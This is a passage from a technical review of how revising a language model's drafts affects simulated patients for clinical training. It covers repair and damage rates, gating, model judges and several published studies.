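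| 40 turns with known faults | Revised reply better | No difference | Revised reply worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent with patient and conversation | 14 (35%) | 22 (55%) | 4 (10%) |
| Follows the rules | 14 (35%) | 24 (60%) | 2 (5%) |
| Better overall | 12 (30%) | 22 (55%) | 6 (15%) |

Revision clearly helped the simulated patients follow the rules. If it made no difference, a split as lopsided as 14 to 2 would occur by chance about once in 240 tries. The overall preference is much less certain, since a split of 12 to 6 would occur by chance about once in four tries. The experts saw no difference in more than half of these cases, which were chosen because something had gone wrong.

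Awkward replies fell from six (15%) to one (2.5%). The added questions about conversation seem to account for this, because awkward replies went back up to 15% when the researchers removed the module that writes those questions. The figure was 7.5% without the module that rewrites rules as questions, and the same for a simple version with none of the modules, in which one prompt asked GPT-4 to evaluate the draft and rewrite it if necessary. That simple version tied with the unrevised replies far more often than the other versions did, so a general request to look for faults apparently left most of them in place. The full method did best against unrevised replies on consistency, rule-following and overall preference.

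A sample of faulty turns contains few good drafts, so it is a poor test of whether revision makes good drafts worse. A second test in the paper's appendix is a better guide because it used 50 turns picked at random. In 34 of them, all five methods gave exactly the same reply, so the full method had left at least those drafts unchanged. The researchers counted these as ties and asked the experts about the other 16.

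Across all 50 turns, the experts preferred the revised reply in nine and the unrevised one in two. For rule-following, the split was seven to two, and for consistency, they preferred the revised reply 15% of the time and the unrevised one 2% of the time. None of the methods produced an awkward reply. Revision therefore rarely made replies worse, but two losses in 50 are compatible with a true rate between about 0.5% and 14%. A loss also doesn't necessarily mean that revision damaged the reply, since the less preferred reply may still be acceptable.

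Nine wins is more than would be expected from the first test. If a fifth of the random drafts were faulty, as in the pilot, that would be about ten drafts, and winning 30% of those would give three wins. The experts may have preferred some rewrites to faultless drafts, or the drafts may have been worse than in the pilot. With numbers this small, the difference could also be luck.

The experts often disagreed with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce, was only 0.21 for rule-following in the faulty cases and 0.23 in the random ones. Agreement on overall preference was higher, at 0.44 in both, even though the rules were written down and overall preference was a matter of taste. One expert explained a choice by saying that the reply had come third on following the rules but felt the most realistic. Random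 disagreement would tend to hide a difference between methods, so it can't easily explain a result of 14 to 2, but it does make it hard to say which individual replies revision had improved.

The larger user study doesn't separate the effect of revising replies from the effect of having rules, because it compared patients that had expert rules with patients that had only a written scenario. The counsellors who made the patients rated those with rules 0.80 points more authentic on a seven-point scale, while other counsellors who read the transcripts rated them 0.31 points more authentic. Revision also didn't fully enforce the rules. One participant reported giving the same feedback repeatedly because the patient didn't always act on it.

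That study also gives some context for the long replies that Hoang and colleagues later got from Roleplay-doh. Average reply length fell from 177 tokens (words or pieces of words) with the scenario alone to 120 with expert rules, and 21 of the 25 patients became briefer. Fourteen of the patients had a rule about being concise or not sharing too much. Roleplay-doh can evidently produce shorter replies when given such rules, though 120 tokens is still long for a reluctant patient.

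GPT-4 Turbo did every step of the final system, from the draft to the rewrite. The experiments therefore show what separate prompts can add when the model stays the same, but not whether a different model would revise better.

### Systems tested only as a whole

*A Large Language Model–Powered Multiagent Framework Emulating Standardized Patients* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among five agents, which are separate model calls with their own tasks. One expands the teacher's settings into a detailed personality, including what the patient wants and how she defends herself. Another splits the case report into small facts and retrieves those relevant to the student's question. A third judges the quality of the question and selects instructions for the reply, and a fourth writes the reply.

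The fifth, the "rethinking agent", checks whether the patient in the draft merely repeats the doctor's question, whether she knows more than a patient should, whether the reply is clinically relevant, and whether it reveals too much at once. If the draft fails, the system makes what the paper calls a "targeted modification" before sending it, which sounds closer to editing marked words than to a full rewrite.

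Physicians assessed replies to a standard set of questions on dental cases without knowing which system had written them. A reply counted as misleading if it was medically inaccurate because of something not in the case report. With Alibaba's Qwen3-32B as the underlying model, 1.28% of the five-agent patient's replies were misleading, compared with 4.72% for a single call to the same model. Accuracy on the case itself did not improve, at 96.15% for the five agents and 97.44% for the single call, a difference that could be due to chance.

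This compares whole systems, so the checking step may have contributed a lot or nothing. It probably didn't cause most of the reduction in invented facts, because none of its four checks directly compares a reply with the case report. Qu and colleagues suggest that retrieving only relevant facts, which happens before drafting, may have reduced invention. An ablation, which removes one part of the system and repeats the test, could have separated these effects, but they did not run one. They also acknowledge that the single model had a much less detailed description of the patient, so some of the difference may come from better instructions to the drafting model.

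In one of their examples, the simulated patient was asked whether her gums bled heavily and whether the bleeding stopped by itself. The five-agent patient answered both questions, then added that she was a bit concerned and wondered whether it could be some kind of inflammation. The single model's patient only described the bleeding. A real patient might well ask about inflammation, and the physicians rated the five-agent patient slightly higher for role-play, at 39.67 out of 40 against 38.83. But the guess evidently got past a check on what a patient should know, so a case writer who did not want the patient to guess would need to give the checker an explicit rule against it.

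The five-agent patient also revealed information more slowly. A simulated doctor needed 13 turns on average to finish the interview, compared with 7.5 for the single model. The check on quantity is meant to slow disclosure, but retrieving a few facts at a time could have the same effect.

*Multi-Stage Patient Role-Playing Framework for Realistic Clinical Interactions* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes an ablation, which Qu and colleagues lack, though it is not quite the one needed here. The paper's Chinese system, MSPRP, builds a reply in three stages. The first gets the medical content and timeline right. The second adds the patient's personality and emotion, using a table of how different patients react in common situations. The third adjusts detail and fluency to suit how well the patient remembers her history, understands medicine and expresses herself. The system doesn't check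 whether a reply needs more revision, so even a reply that was good after the first stage goes through the other two. Its inputs also include the patient's diagnosis, so the drafting model's instructions have to keep the model from revealing it.

The test used doctors' questions from a data set of 591 gastroenterology cases, built from the records and conversations of 150 real patients and then expanded with a model. A separate model, Qwen2.5-14B, scored the replies from 1 to 5. The table shows the results for the small model Qwen2.5-7B.

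| Stages used | Fits the persona | Factually consistent | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.748 | 3.795 | 3.824 |
| Content only | 3.777 | 3.818 | 3.846 |
| Personality only | 3.821 | 3.835 | 3.882 |
| Expression only | 3.786 | 3.828 | 3.859 |
| Personality, expression, content | 3.816 | 3.846 | 3.876 |
| Content, expression, personality | 3.836 | 3.843 | 3.886 |
| Content, personality, expression | 3.905 | 3.918 | 3.942 |

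The order of the stages matters more than their number. Running the personality, expression and content stages in that order did no better on persona than running the personality stage alone. Establishing the facts first and adjusting the language last worked best, perhaps because a late medical-content stage flattens the voice that earlier stages created.

Jiang and colleagues report no test of the content and personality stages without the final expression stage, so the gain from the last revision is unknown. Running the expression stage alone doesn't measure that gain, because the stage then has no earlier text to revise. The improvements are also small. On a five-point scale, the full method added 0.157 points for persona with the 7B model and 0.069 with the larger Qwen2.5-72B, and the judge came from the same family as the models it was judging. Jiang and colleagues also compared the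 replies with what the real patients had said. With all three stages, the 7B model's score on BLEU-1, a common measure of shared words, rose from 0.183 to 0.203, but the content stage alone had already raised it to 0.200, so most of this gain came before any later stage could revise the text.

### Adding the reviser and the checkers separately

*EMSDialog* comes closer to measuring the revision step alone, although it revises whole conversations of more than 100 lines that will serve as training data. Qwen3-32B plans a conversation from an ambulance report, writes it, and then rewrites it to sound more natural. Three checkers supply feedback:

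- An ordinary program extracts medical terms from the report and the conversation, then lists those that are missing or invented. It accepts close equivalents as well as exact matches.
- A second program checks that the topics follow an order that ambulance crews would use.
- A model compares the style with a list of requirements written by an emergency medicine expert and proposes changes.

The reviser receives the conversation, the ambulance report, the permitted order of topics, the style requirements and two real conversations as examples. It returns a complete new version, which goes through all three checks again. The first check compares medical terms with the ambulance report, so it can detect when a more natural sentence has lost a symptom, a safeguard that Roleplay-doh lacks. A single correction was often not enough for texts of this length. Correcting facts and topics in the earlier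 stages had taken 4.3 rounds on average, so the developers set the limit at five rounds.

They then built the system up one part at a time. Adding the reviser without any checkers made the conversations more realistic and more varied, while factual accuracy stayed about the same. Adding the checkers improved accuracy the most. The share of medical terms in the conversation that matched the report rose by 5.7%, and the share of the report's terms that appeared in the conversation rose by 15.6%. But the checkers also corrected the plan and the first draft, so not all of the improvement came from better revision.

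Tests with one checker at a time suggest that revision mostly improves what the checker looks for. With only the style checker, 90.35% of lines sounded realistic, almost the same as with all three checkers, but only 89.93% of medical terms matched the report. With only the medical-term checker, 94.27% of terms matched. With only the topic-order checker, the topics followed a logical sequence, but the overall ranking was the worst of the three. For a simulated patient, this would mean that a checker limited to diagnoses and stage directions does little to prevent errors in the patient's dates or way of speaking.

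The realism scores in these tests call for some caution because a model assigned them. In the paper's main comparison, model judges rated 78.48% of a rival system's lines as realistic, while an emergency medicine professional accepted only 35.42%. For EMSDialog's own conversations, both figures were about 90%. The professional did not judge the versions with parts removed, so the only evidence of the reviser's contribution to realism is the model's scores.

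*EMSDialog* also reports how often its checkers were wrong, which few of these systems do. The researchers read the style checker's criticisms of 43 conversations and found 77% of them correct. Of the mistaken ones, 56.9% cited a real rule that the text had not broken. In one case, the checker flagged the medic's partner for reading out vital signs, which the rules explicitly allowed. Another 15.8% cited rules that did not exist, such as a requirement that the dispatcher give full details of the scene in the first turn. In the remaining 27.3%, the text had a fault, but the checker cited the wrong rule.

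So about one criticism in six reported a fault that did not exist, and roughly one in sixteen described a real fault in misleading terms. The study did not measure how many faults the style checker missed. The program that compares medical terms found about 86% of the errors that the researchers planted in the lists of terms, and nearly one in five of its reports was false.

These error rates matter more in a live interview than when preparing training data. Researchers can discard any ambulance conversation that turns out badly, but a simulated patient has to answer a trainee within seconds. If most of its drafts are acceptable, even a fairly accurate checker will send many good replies to the reviser.

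## How to count the errors a revision removes and adds

A reviser that repairs most bad drafts can still make a system worse, because it can also spoil good ones. Whether revision helps depends on three numbers:

- p is the share of drafts that are acceptable before revision.
- f is the share of unacceptable drafts that the reviser repairs.
- d is the share of acceptable drafts that the reviser damages.

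Designers can define "acceptable" as they like, provided they apply the same test to the draft and the revision.

### The share of acceptable replies after revision

Suppose that 80% of a simulated patient's drafts are good, and that the reviser repairs 70% of the bad ones and damages 5% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 drafts, 800 are good and 200 are bad. The reviser repairs 140 bad drafts and damages 40 good ones, so trainees receive 900 good replies instead of 800.

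In general, a share p(1 − d) of the replies start good and stay good, and a share (1 − p)f start bad and become good. After revising everything, the acceptable share is therefore:

p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f

Now suppose the designers keep the same reviser but switch to a better drafting model that gets 98% of its drafts right. Out of 1,000 drafts, the reviser damages 49 of the 980 good ones and repairs 14 of the 20 bad ones. Revision therefore raises the number of bad replies from 20 to 55.

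Revision breaks even when the share of drafts it damages, pd, equals the share it repairs, (1 − p)f, or when d = f(1 − p)/p. With f = 0.7, the break-even damage rate is 17.5% at p = 0.80 but only 1.4% at p = 0.98, where there are 49 good drafts for every bad one. A better drafting model lowers the break-even rate, so a team that upgrades its drafting model should test the reviser again.

Both values of p are plausible for simulated patients. In the Roleplay-doh pilot, 20% of replies were faulty, while the checker of Bonzi and colleagues sent 3.6% of turns for correction, though the two studies used different standards. If only 3.6% of drafts were actually bad, a reviser with f = 0.7 would add more errors than it removed if it damaged more than 2.6% of the good ones.

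The rates f and d describe a whole setup, not just the reviser. In *Correction and Corruption*, which uses the same formula, Reitich (2026) gave two small models 500 arithmetic problems and had each solve them again after reading the other's worked solutions. After reading Mistral's solutions, Llama 3.2 fixed 32 of its 81 wrong answers but spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones. After reading Llama's solutions, Mistral fixed 263 of its 327 wrong answers and spoiled only 10 of its 173 right ones.

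If each revision fixes a constant share f of the unacceptable drafts and spoils a constant share d of the acceptable ones, repeated revision moves the acceptable share towards f/(f + d), wherever it started. With f = 0.7 and d = 0.05, the limit is 0.933, so repeated revision would raise an acceptable share of 0.80 and lower one of 0.98. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this limit in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, using two rates from an earlier paper, *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024). They had eight models answer the same questions over five further rounds, and the predicted curves fitted the results closely.

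### Revising only the drafts a gate selects

A gate keeps most good drafts away from the reviser. Suppose it flags 90% of bad drafts and 10% of good ones. At p = 0.98, out of 1,000 drafts, it flags 18 of the 20 bad ones and 98 of the 980 good ones. On average the reviser repairs 12.6 of those 18 and damages 4.9 of those 98, so the share of acceptable drafts rises to about 0.988. The table uses the same reviser throughout.

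| Acceptable drafts (p) | Break-even damage rate without a gate | Acceptable after revising everything | Acceptable with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 17.5% | 0.900 | 0.922 |
| 0.95 | 3.7% | 0.938 | 0.977 |
| 0.98 | 1.4% | 0.945 | 0.988 |

This assumes that f and d are the same among flagged drafts as among all drafts, but d may well be higher among flagged drafts. Good drafts that the gate flags often look like bad ones. For example, when a patient mentions the diabetes she has had for years, the reviser may misread the reply for the same reason the checker did. The reviser may also receive a report of a breach that doesn't exist, and the easiest way to comply is to delete something.

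At p = 0.98, this gate stops helping once the reviser damages 12.9% of the good drafts it receives. At 50%, the gate does no better than revising everything. A rise in f may offset some of this damage, since the breaches a gate catches most easily may also be the easiest to repair.

### Repairs and damage on factual questions

*Return or Revise?* (Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues, 2026) measured the errors that revision removed and added on 25,870 factual questions. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, first answered each question from memory. A search system then fetched five Wikipedia passages, and the same model revised its answer after reading them. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, judged the draft and the revision against the same list of accepted answers.

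Revision repaired 9.3% to 13.4% of all drafts and damaged 3.1% to 3.3%, depending on the search method. In one case, the draft correctly gave 1947 as the year the Golden State Warriors first won the basketball championship, but the retrieved passages were about recent teams, and the reviser changed the answer to 2015.

These percentages are shares of all drafts, so they need converting before they go into the formula. With dense retrieval, which matches passages by meaning, 47.38% of the drafts were right and 52.62% were wrong. Revision corrected 9.32% of all drafts, which is 17.7% of the wrong ones (f = 9.32/52.62). It made 3.05% of all drafts wrong, which is 6.4% of the right ones (d = 3.05/47.38). Revising every draft raised accuracy to 53.65%.

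The overall rates conceal large differences between the three sets of questions. The table shows them for dense retrieval.

| Questions | Right before revision (p) | Repaired (f) | Damaged (d) | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open (web searches) | 47.4% | 28.6% | 8.8% | 58.3% |
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 78.2% | 33.6% | 3.6% | 82.7% |
| PopQA (many obscure facts) | 30.1% | 12.9% | 9.6% | 36.2% |
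| All | 47.4% | 17.7% | 6.4% | 53.7% |

If the overall repair and damage rates held on TriviaQA, accuracy would fall from 78.2% to 77.0%. Instead it rose to 82.7%, because the model repaired more and damaged less on questions that were easier for it. A human annotator who checked 156 TriviaQA pairs found more damage (9.0%) than repair (6.4%), but in a sample that small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

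Reitich also found that rates vary with difficulty. When the mix of arithmetic problems changed, using separate rates for each difficulty level cut the average prediction error from 7.1 to 3.8 percentage points. For a simulated patient, this means measuring f and d in interviews like those trainees will hold.

Kashani Motlagh and colleagues then trained a gate to predict, from the question, draft and passages, whether a revision would help or harm. It allowed 94% to 96% of the repairs but also 38% to 46% of the damaging revisions. Using the gate gave accuracy 1.1 to 1.3 points higher than revising every draft.

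A second gate predicted only whether the draft was right. With dense retrieval, its accuracy was 0.7 points lower than the first gate's, and it allowed 74% of the damaging revisions. With the other two search methods, the gap was smaller and could be due to chance. Still, simulated-patient systems usually check whether the draft is bad, and this result suggests that predicting what the reviser would do to it may work better.

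The same figures suggest that revision damages a larger share of flagged correct drafts than of correct drafts overall. The simpler gate sent 57.8% of all drafts for revision. If it flagged correct drafts less often than wrong ones, it flagged fewer than 57.8% of the correct drafts, yet these included 74% of the ones that revision would damage. Revision would therefore damage more than 8% of the flagged correct drafts, compared with 6.4% of all correct drafts.

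These rates may not carry over to role-play. The questions had short answers, fewer than half the drafts were right, and the same small model wrote and revised them. With GPT-OSS-20B, a larger open model, revision damaged only 1.2% to 1.6% of drafts. With dense retrieval, choosing between the draft and a fresh answer written from the passages gave 57.1% accuracy, compared with 55.0% for choosing between the draft and its revision.

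### Why one score hides damage

Totals before and after revision show only the net change. In an earlier experiment that Reitich reanalyses, GPT-4 corrected its own answers to 200 school mathematics problems, and the number right fell from 191 to 183. It may have made eight right answers wrong and corrected none, or made 17 wrong and corrected all nine that were wrong before. The reviser is useless in the first case, but in the second it is good at correcting errors and needs a check that decides which revisions to accept.

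In role-play, a single revision can also improve one quality of a reply and worsen another. If only broken rules are counted, the depressed patient's over-edited reply about "persistent sleep difficulties" would count as a repair, even though the revision removed the date and the patient's voice.

Bonzi and colleagues report that their checker's score rose in 79.5% of corrections. This percentage is not the same as f, because the score covers only agreement with the patient's file, and a reply can rise from 4 to 6 out of 10 and still miss the pass mark of 8. In their main test, adding the checker and corrector raised the share of the file's facts that the patient mentioned from 52.2% to 54.3%, while the relevance score fell from 4.97 to 4.83 out of 5. Both changes are small, and the first may not be an improvement, since a patient who volunteers facts nobody asked for would also score higher.

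Models can also fail the same role in opposite ways. In *RoleFUZZER*, Ghate, Saxon and colleagues (2026) had models play a menacing game character who must still respect a player's safety signals. Two open models overrode the signals, while Claude Haiku 4.5 broke character. A single role-following score could rate these failures equally, although they need opposite corrections.

### A paired test

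A paired test scores each draft and its revision separately, then counts how the scores changed. The drafts should be a random sample from ordinary interviews, because a sample of known failures, like the one in Roleplay-doh's main test, can measure f but not d. But at p = 0.98, 1,000 random drafts include only about 20 bad ones, so the team may need to collect more bad drafts to estimate f. These extra drafts should be excluded when estimating p.

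Confirming a low damage rate d takes a large sample. To show with 95% confidence that d is below 1.4%, a team needs to check about 210 good drafts after revision and find no damage, and it needs more drafts if it finds any.

The reviser should rewrite every draft in the test, including those a gate would let through unrevised, while the team records the gate's decisions. Otherwise the team can't tell which repairs the gate prevented. The reviser's prompt must also stay fixed. In one of Reitich's tests, a model revised 357 programs that already worked and broke 28 of them. When its prompt also included material from another model, it broke 100.

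Raters should score each reply without knowing whether it is a draft or a revision, and should not see the two versions side by side. The table gives four separate scores for the depressed patient's draft, which contains a stage direction and a self-diagnosis, and for the over-edited revision.

| Score | Question for the rater | What the rater needs | Draft | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Does the reply follow the persona's written rules? | Rules, conversation | Fail | Pass |
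| Facts | Does it match the case file and include the expected facts? | Case file, list of expected facts | Pass | Fail |
| Voice | Does it sound like this patient at this point? | Persona, conversation | Pass | Fail |
| Safety | Is it free of content that could harm the trainee? | Safety rules | Pass | Pass |

The case author has to list the expected facts in advance, because a rater who reads only the revision can't tell that "since March" is missing.

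If an acceptable reply must pass all four, both versions are unacceptable and the pair counts as neither repair nor damage. The separate scores show a repair on rules and damage on facts and voice. A team should report f and d for each score as well as for the whole reply, then decide which losses it can tolerate, since losing a date may be better than revealing the diagnosis.

Raters can then compare the two versions side by side to catch losses too small to make a reply fail. The versions should appear in random order, as in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (Lu, Jeuring and Gatt, 2025), where 38 people chose between lines written by a model and by a person. At least some pairs need several raters, since even the expert counsellors in Roleplay-doh often disagreed.

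### How far to trust a model as judge

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so many studies use a model as the judge. *When Should a Virtual Patient Ask?* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared scores from four recent models and nursing experts for how well simulated patients asked for information in 40 conversations with nursing students. For overall quality, the models' rankings correlated with the experts' at 0.63 to 0.79, where 1 means the same order. But the models' average scores ranged from 3.18 to 4.43 out of 5, while the experts' average was 4.04.

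Claude Opus 5.5's ranking was the closest to the experts', but it gave the lowest average score. So a judge can rank replies much as experts do and still differ from them on which replies are acceptable. The values of p, f and d would all depend on the choice of judge if a reply needed a score of 4 to pass. A team should set the pass mark for each judge by comparing that judge's scores with human ratings.

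*DischargeBench* found the reverse pattern for conversation quality. Its judge agreed with physicians about the general level almost as well as the physicians agreed with each other (0.82 against 0.87), but neither the judge nor the physicians ranked the conversations consistently. On clinical status, the judge also tended to report harm where physicians saw none. In a paired test, a judge with this tendency would mark good drafts as bad and harmless revisions as damaging.

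Model judges seem better at marking checklists than at rating voice. In the French study, Bonzi and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.08) between GPT-4o-mini's scores for naturalness and human ratings of 12 conversations, although the human raters barely agreed with each other either. The model did better at marking which exam checklist items the students had covered. Its agreement with human evaluators was 0.41 over 67 conversations, and 0.85 for cases with only a patient and no documents to analyse.

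Other studies of role-play disagree about how good judges are:

- Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PersonaEval*, asked models which character had spoken a line. The best model was right 68.8% of the time and people 90.8%. The researchers had deliberately kept only hard cases, and newer models may do better.
- *CPO* (2025) compared judges with people on 200 pairs of role-play conversations. The best judge chose the same one as people in 73.9% of the pairs on which all five annotators agreed. Accuracy was lower when the annotators disagreed.
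- *From Facts to Insights* (2026) reports correlations of 0.82 and 0.84 between GPT-5.1's scores and those of two annotators, close to the annotators' correlation with each other (0.88).

A judge may also let one quality influence its score for another. *TRACE Bench* (2026) warns that fluency, length, theatricality and fidelity to the persona can merge into one overall impression. Scoring each quality in a separate call should reduce this risk.

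Most comparisons of drafts and revisions involve only model-written text, which may be harder for a model to judge. In a study by Lu and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash rated the quality of lines without first seeing rated examples. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.63 for lines written by people, but not at all for lines written by a model. Adding six rated examples to the prompt raised the correlation for model-written lines to about 0.66. The validation used one negotiation exercise and an older judge, but adding examples is easy enough to try with any judge.

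A judge that gives the same verdict every time can still be inaccurate. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 models in 541,000 judgments and found that consistent judges often had a severe bias towards a reply's position in the prompt. A side-by-side test should therefore present each pair in both orders. The paper found almost none of the bias towards longer replies that earlier studies reported. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), information about a text's source or date changed verdicts, and the judges' explanations often didn't mention it, so the prompt should not reveal which version is the revision.

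A judge's random errors can look like repairs and damage by the reviser. Suppose 980 of 1,000 drafts are good, and the reviser changes only the wording, never whether a reply is good or bad. The judge rejects every bad reply but also rejects 5% of good ones at random. It will reject 69 drafts, 49 of them good, and then accept the revisions of about 47 of those 49. It will also reject the revisions of about 47 of the 931 drafts it accepted. The team would measure f at about 0.67 and d at 0.05, almost the same as in the first example, although the reviser repaired and damaged nothing. The effect is smaller if the judge makes the same mistakes on a draft and its revision.

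*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's error rates in its estimates instead of treating the judge's verdicts as correct. For repair and damage, it also helps to have people read every pair on which the verdict changed, about 93 in this example, and a random sample of the other pairs, because a judge can miss changes. An annotator who checked 470 pairs from *Return or Revise?* confirmed 23 of the judge's 26 cases of damage and 29 of its 37 repairs, and found four cases of damage and 11 repairs that the judge had missed.

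## Why a second model can repair a draft: ability, feedback and repeated attempts

The repair rate f measures how often a reviser succeeds where the drafting model failed, but not why. The reviser may be the more capable model and might have written a good reply without seeing the draft. A model may also do better work when told to review a text than when told to write one. Or the draft may contain something the reviser can use. The cause matters to a designer because the drafting model is worth keeping only if its drafts contain something useful.

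### Separating ability, format and content

Ning and colleagues, who found that stronger revisers often answer afresh instead of revising, measured these three effects separately. They ran every question under four conditions:

- Draft: the drafting model answers the question.
- Revision: the reviser receives the question and the draft, looks for errors and gives its own best answer.
- Fresh answer: the reviser receives only the question.
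- Empty draft: the reviser receives the same instructions as for revision, but with a placeholder instead of the draft.

The placeholder has the right format but no useful content. For a multiple-choice question it is two vague reasons and an arbitrary letter, and for a programming problem it is a program that does nothing.

The total gain from revision is the accuracy after revision minus the accuracy of the draft. It splits into three differences:

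revision − draft = (fresh answer − draft) + (empty draft − fresh answer) + (revision − empty draft)

The first difference measures how much more or less able the reviser is than the other model, since neither sees a draft. The second measures what the review format adds. The third measures the value of the draft's content, because the two prompts differ only in the draft.

In one test, GPT-4o-mini drafted answers to 198 graduate-level science questions and Gemini 3 Flash revised them. The drafts were right 33.3% of the time and the revised answers 87.4%. Gemini was right 89.9% of the time without a draft and 90.4% when given an empty draft to revise. Gemini's greater ability therefore accounts for a gain of 56.6 points and the revision format for 0.5, while the content of the drafts lowered accuracy by 3.0 points, a loss that could be due to chance.

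The table adds a second pair of models and 1,054 programming problems. In the first four rows the reviser is the stronger model, and in the last four the models have swapped roles. Accuracy is in per cent and the three effects are in percentage points.

| Drafting model → reviser | Task | Draft | Revised | Ability | Format | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini → Gemini 3 Flash | Science | 33.3 | 87.4 | +56.6 | +0.5 | −3.0 |
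| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite → GPT-5-mini | Science | 61.6 | 79.3 | +14.6 | −1.5 | +4.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini → Gemini 3 Flash | Code | 28.5 | 78.1 | +14.6 | +42.9 | −7.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite → GPT-5-mini | Code | 50.6 | 83.9 | +10.5 | +25.9 | −3.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash → GPT-4o-mini | Science | 89.9 | 57.6 | −55.6 | −3.5 | +26.8 |
| GPT-5-mini → Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Science | 77.3 | 72.2 | −14.6 | −5.1 | +14.6 |
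| Gemini 3 Flash → GPT-4o-mini | Code | 43.7 | 51.6 | −15.6 | −1.7 | +25.1 |
| GPT-5-mini → Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Code | 59.5 | 64.6 | −7.3 | +9.2 | +3.2 |

On code, a strong reviser did worse with a weak draft than with an empty one, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance for either pair. For GPT-5-mini, the loss grew from 0.6 points on easy problems to 5.1 on hard ones. Ning and colleagues think the reviser kept fragile details of the weak program, such as the way it read its input, when starting again would have worked better.

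Most of the gain on code came from the draft's format. The researchers suggest that even when the draft is an empty program, the reviser tends to complete it so that it runs, including the parts that handle input and output. If so, a better prompt for writing the answer from scratch might achieve much the same gain.

Strong drafts helped weak revisers. GPT-4o-mini answered 30.8% of the science questions correctly with an empty draft and 57.6% with Gemini's draft. But Gemini's draft alone was right 89.9% of the time, so sending it unrevised would have been far more accurate. On code, however, the weaker revisers improved on the stronger models' drafts by 5.1 and 7.9 points.

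A stronger reviser can also replace a right answer with its own mistake. According to the published counts, GPT-5-mini corrected 51 of Flash Lite's 76 wrong science answers and made 16 of the 122 right ones wrong. In 11 of those 16 cases, it also got the question wrong when given no draft and when given an empty one.

### What this suggests for role-play

Ning and colleagues did not test role-play, so their results apply to it only by inference. If the reviser is better at role-play than the drafter, the simplest design is to have it play the patient without a draft. A patient's reply is probably closer to code than to a multiple-choice answer, because there are many ways to write it and each phrase constrains the next. A stiff draft could therefore lead a good reviser to write stiffly.

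The drafting model may still be worth keeping if it can do something the reviser can't. For example, a small model trained on real patients' speech might write a more convincing voice than a large general model that follows rules better. A designer could test this by running the same four conditions on a sample of interviews, with a bland line such as "Well, you know how it is" as the empty draft.

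The closest published evidence is *Adaptive Multi-Agent Response Refinement in Conversational Systems* (Jeong, Elangovan and colleagues, 2025). It describes a system with separate revisers for facts, persona and coherence, and a planner that selects which to run and in what order. On a set of role-play dialogues, with GPT-4o-mini as the base model, the system raised the average score from 52.5 out of 100 without revision to 63.0. Self-Refine, in which one model criticises and rewrites its own reply, scored 52.1. Four other revision methods scored well below the unrevised replies, between 21.3 and 45.6.

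This suggests that how a system divides the work can matter as much as which model it uses. But a model assigned the scores, and over half of the gain came from "engagingness", which rose from 2.02 to 2.52 out of 3. A withdrawn, depressed patient should not be engaging, so the same revision could make the character less realistic.

Jeong and colleagues also compared revising a model's replies with using a stronger model, in conversations where replies had to suit the user's profile and include correct facts. Claude 3 Sonnet, with several revisers built on the same model, scored 2.56 out of 3 for coherence and 2.00 for naturalness. Unrevised replies from the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 2.50 and 2.10. The revised replies were clearly better only on engagingness, 2.80 to 2.32, and the stronger model did about as well on the other qualities. However, revising the stronger model's replies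 raised all four scores, so revision can still help a stronger model.

### When the feedback is always right

A revision may fail because the checker missed an error and so never reported it to the reviser. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, eliminated this possibility by using rules that a program can check. After each attempt, the program listed every remaining breach, and the model had up to eight revisions to fix them all.

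They gave 19 models three groups of 480 tasks. The first group required the models to keep certain words and write an exact number of words. The second mostly required particular words in particular places. The third required a set number of sentences and either banned certain words or limited the length of each sentence. A model succeeded at a task only if a single version of its text met every requirement.

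Average success across the three groups ranged from 17.4% for the small Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Claude Opus 5 at 99.0%. Below the top models, size was a poor guide to success. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 75.8% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the 70B version. The weaker models had complete and correct feedback, so their failures must come from how they used it.

Jiang and colleagues gave ten models the same texts and varied only the number of words to add or remove. Qwen3 32B tended to cut too much and add too little. Another Qwen model typically left the word count unchanged, whether it was asked to cut ten words, add twenty, or do something in between.

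A good reviser might also succeed only because it starts from its own, better drafts. To test this, Jiang and colleagues gave different revisers the same drafts for 240 of the word-count tasks. The table shows how often each reviser succeeded.

| Drafts written by | Llama 3.1 8B as reviser | Other model as reviser |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2% | Gemma 2 9B: 33.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2% | Qwen3 14B: 17.1% |
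| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2% | GLM-4 9B: 12.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 81.2% | Gemma 2 9B: 25.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 84.6% | Qwen3 14B: 15.8% |
| GLM-4 9B | 85.4% | GLM-4 9B: 8.3% |

Llama led by at least 42 points regardless of which model wrote the draft. The difference between its success with its own drafts and with other models' drafts could be due to chance. A team choosing a reviser can copy this design by giving every candidate the same drafts and feedback.

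The group with banned words and sentence limits is the most relevant to a simulated patient, because it resembles a rule such as "at most three sentences, and never say 'depression'". GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash obeyed every rule in at least 96% of their first drafts and in at least 99% after one revision, so a reviser has little left to fix on such rules when the models are this strong.

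A program can't check most persona rules, so feedback on them comes from a checker that can make mistakes. The checker in the ambulance study, for example, sometimes reported faults that did not exist. A reviser that follows instructions perfectly will act on false reports too, so the 99.8% figure doesn't predict how well a complete simulated-patient system would perform.

### What makes fallible feedback useful

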